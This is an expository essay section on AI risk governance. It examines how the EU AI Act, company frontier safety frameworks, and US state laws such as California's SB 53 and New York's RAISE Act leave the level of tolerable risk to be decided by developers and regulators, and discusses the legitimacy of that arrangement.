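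In the United States, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) observes that pollsters have rarely measured the public's preferences about AI oversight against the trade-offs involved. The institute tried to do so in June by polling 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, weighting the results by demographics and 2024 presidential vote. The poll was about which kind of regulation voters prefer. To find a tolerable level of risk, a survey would have to offer people a stated risk together with a stated benefit and vary both, as health economists do with treatments. Even then, answers about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction might mean little, since most people have no practice with such numbers.

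### Contested values in the EU's AI Act

The most thorough application of normative ambiguity to AI concerns everyday decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) examined the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and sets conditions for others. They drew on Renn's account of risk governance, worked through four values, and argued that assessors cannot measure a risk to a fundamental right until somebody has decided what the right means.

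| Value | Competing understandings | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Avoiding treatment of people as mere objects; securing their consent; letting them lead self-determined lives | When a decision based only on a score is degrading, and when to forbid it |
| Privacy and control over one's information | Control over personal data; freedom to develop without the pressure of being watched | Whether anonymous data is enough, or whether fear of surveillance also counts as harm |
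| Fairness and non-discrimination | Equal results for groups; equal error rates; judging each person individually | Which measure to use, and in which part of life |
| The common good | Solidarity and shared services; a fair spread of risks and gains | Whether to count effects on society that no single person can prove |

Fairness in lending shows why better data would not settle these questions. Suppose a bank can predict perfectly who will repay a loan, and that 50 of 100 applicants from one neighbourhood will repay, compared with 20 of 100 from another. If the bank lends to those 70 people, every reliable applicant gets a loan, which satisfies one common definition of fairness. But the bank approves half of the first group and only a fifth of the second, which violates another definition that requires equal approval rates. To equalise the rates with the same number of loans, the bank would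 have to refuse 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would not. The prediction is already perfect, so no further evidence could show which policy is right.

Orwat and colleagues call all of this normative ambiguity, but part of it looks like what Renn calls interpretative ambiguity. Two officials may accept the 30-point gap in approvals but disagree about whether it is discrimination or an accurate prediction of who will repay. That dispute is interpretative, like the one over Th17 cells. It becomes normative if they agree that the gap is discrimination but disagree about how much of it to allow for the sake of efficient lending.

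#### Who ends up deciding

Courts and parliaments normally decide how far one right may give way to another by asking whether a restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Orwat and colleagues found that the proposed Act would leave many of these decisions to others. The Commission would sort uses of AI into risk classes, using criteria that it would largely have to interpret itself. Private standards bodies would write technical standards, and a company that followed them could presume that it complied with the law. Where the standards gave no rule, the company would choose the fairness measure, the error rate and the level of remaining risk it considered acceptable, and in most cases certify its own system.

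Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the analysis for the Act as adopted, and the main finding stands. If anything, the law spreads the decisions more widely. A provider may now judge for itself whether a system on the high-risk list poses a significant risk. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and so must also decide what those rights require. The European Parliament had wanted general principles for all AI systems, whatever their risk, but the negotiators dropped them.

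Other complaints about the proposal apply less to the final Act, which bans more practices, including certain kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition, and lets people complain to the authorities if they think a company has broken the rules. The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. This threshold is precise, but it measures computation and does not define how much risk is tolerable.

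Orwat and colleagues contrast AI with workplace safety, where knowledge of doses and effects can support a limit. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because HSE's limits for workers also rest on value judgements.

### Company thresholds, codes and state laws

Developers of frontier AI likewise decide for themselves what level of catastrophic risk is tolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

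The frameworks that followed mostly describe what models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels". Neither company states a probability of disaster above which it would stop.

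A good reason to base thresholds on abilities is that they are easier to test than probabilities. A laboratory can find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but it can only guess how many novices would try. However, a threshold only marks where precautions begin. The normative question is how much risk may remain after the precautions, and in OpenAI's framework the answer depends on the meaning of "sufficiently".

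The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes a little further by requiring companies that sign it to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. The criteria must include measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They have to show their standard to the regulator, but they propose it themselves.

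California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify such a risk. The law sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its likelihood, so one company could read "material" as one chance in ten and another as one in a million.

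New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. None of these provisions requires a company to keep the chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure.

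Governments have not agreed on a figure for tolerable AI risk either. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside tests "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call set no common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

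President Trump said that month that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The concern about China is a serious argument for tolerating more risk, because refusing a risk protects nobody if a rival will take it anyway. But the argument depends on a prediction about what the rival would do, and each side can cite the other as its reason for going ahead.

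### Whether developers should set the level

Developers know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks when a new ability appears, while a legislature may take years. If a government set a maximum acceptable probability today, it would have no reliable way to measure the risk, and companies would have an incentive to produce estimates just below the limit.

Regulators in other industries also commonly delegate to companies. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how Australia's financial regulator expects managers to identify and control their own firms' risks, with specialists and independent reviewers checking them. But Fry also lists defining the tolerable level of risk as a basic task of a regulator, and AI laws have mostly left that task to companies.

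The legitimacy objection concerns whose losses the developer counts. A court must find a public interest that justifies an intrusion on a right, whereas Orwat and colleagues argue that a company weighs the intrusion against its own profit. The same worry applies to catastrophic risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A developer also keeps the money and standing it gains from a launch, while everyone shares the danger. Its threshold could therefore be too high even if its staff were honest and its estimates were perfect.

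Developers could still reasonably supply much of the evidence that Renn's assessors would need. But in frontier AI, the same company often assesses the risk, decides whether to tolerate it and profits from the decision. Orwat and colleagues would delegate only where outsiders can verify what the company reports, and they want legislatures to make the main decisions about values beforehand, together with the people affected. Audits like those in Illinois could provide that verification, but without a public standard, an auditor can check only whether a company has kept to its own threshold, not whether the threshold was too lax.
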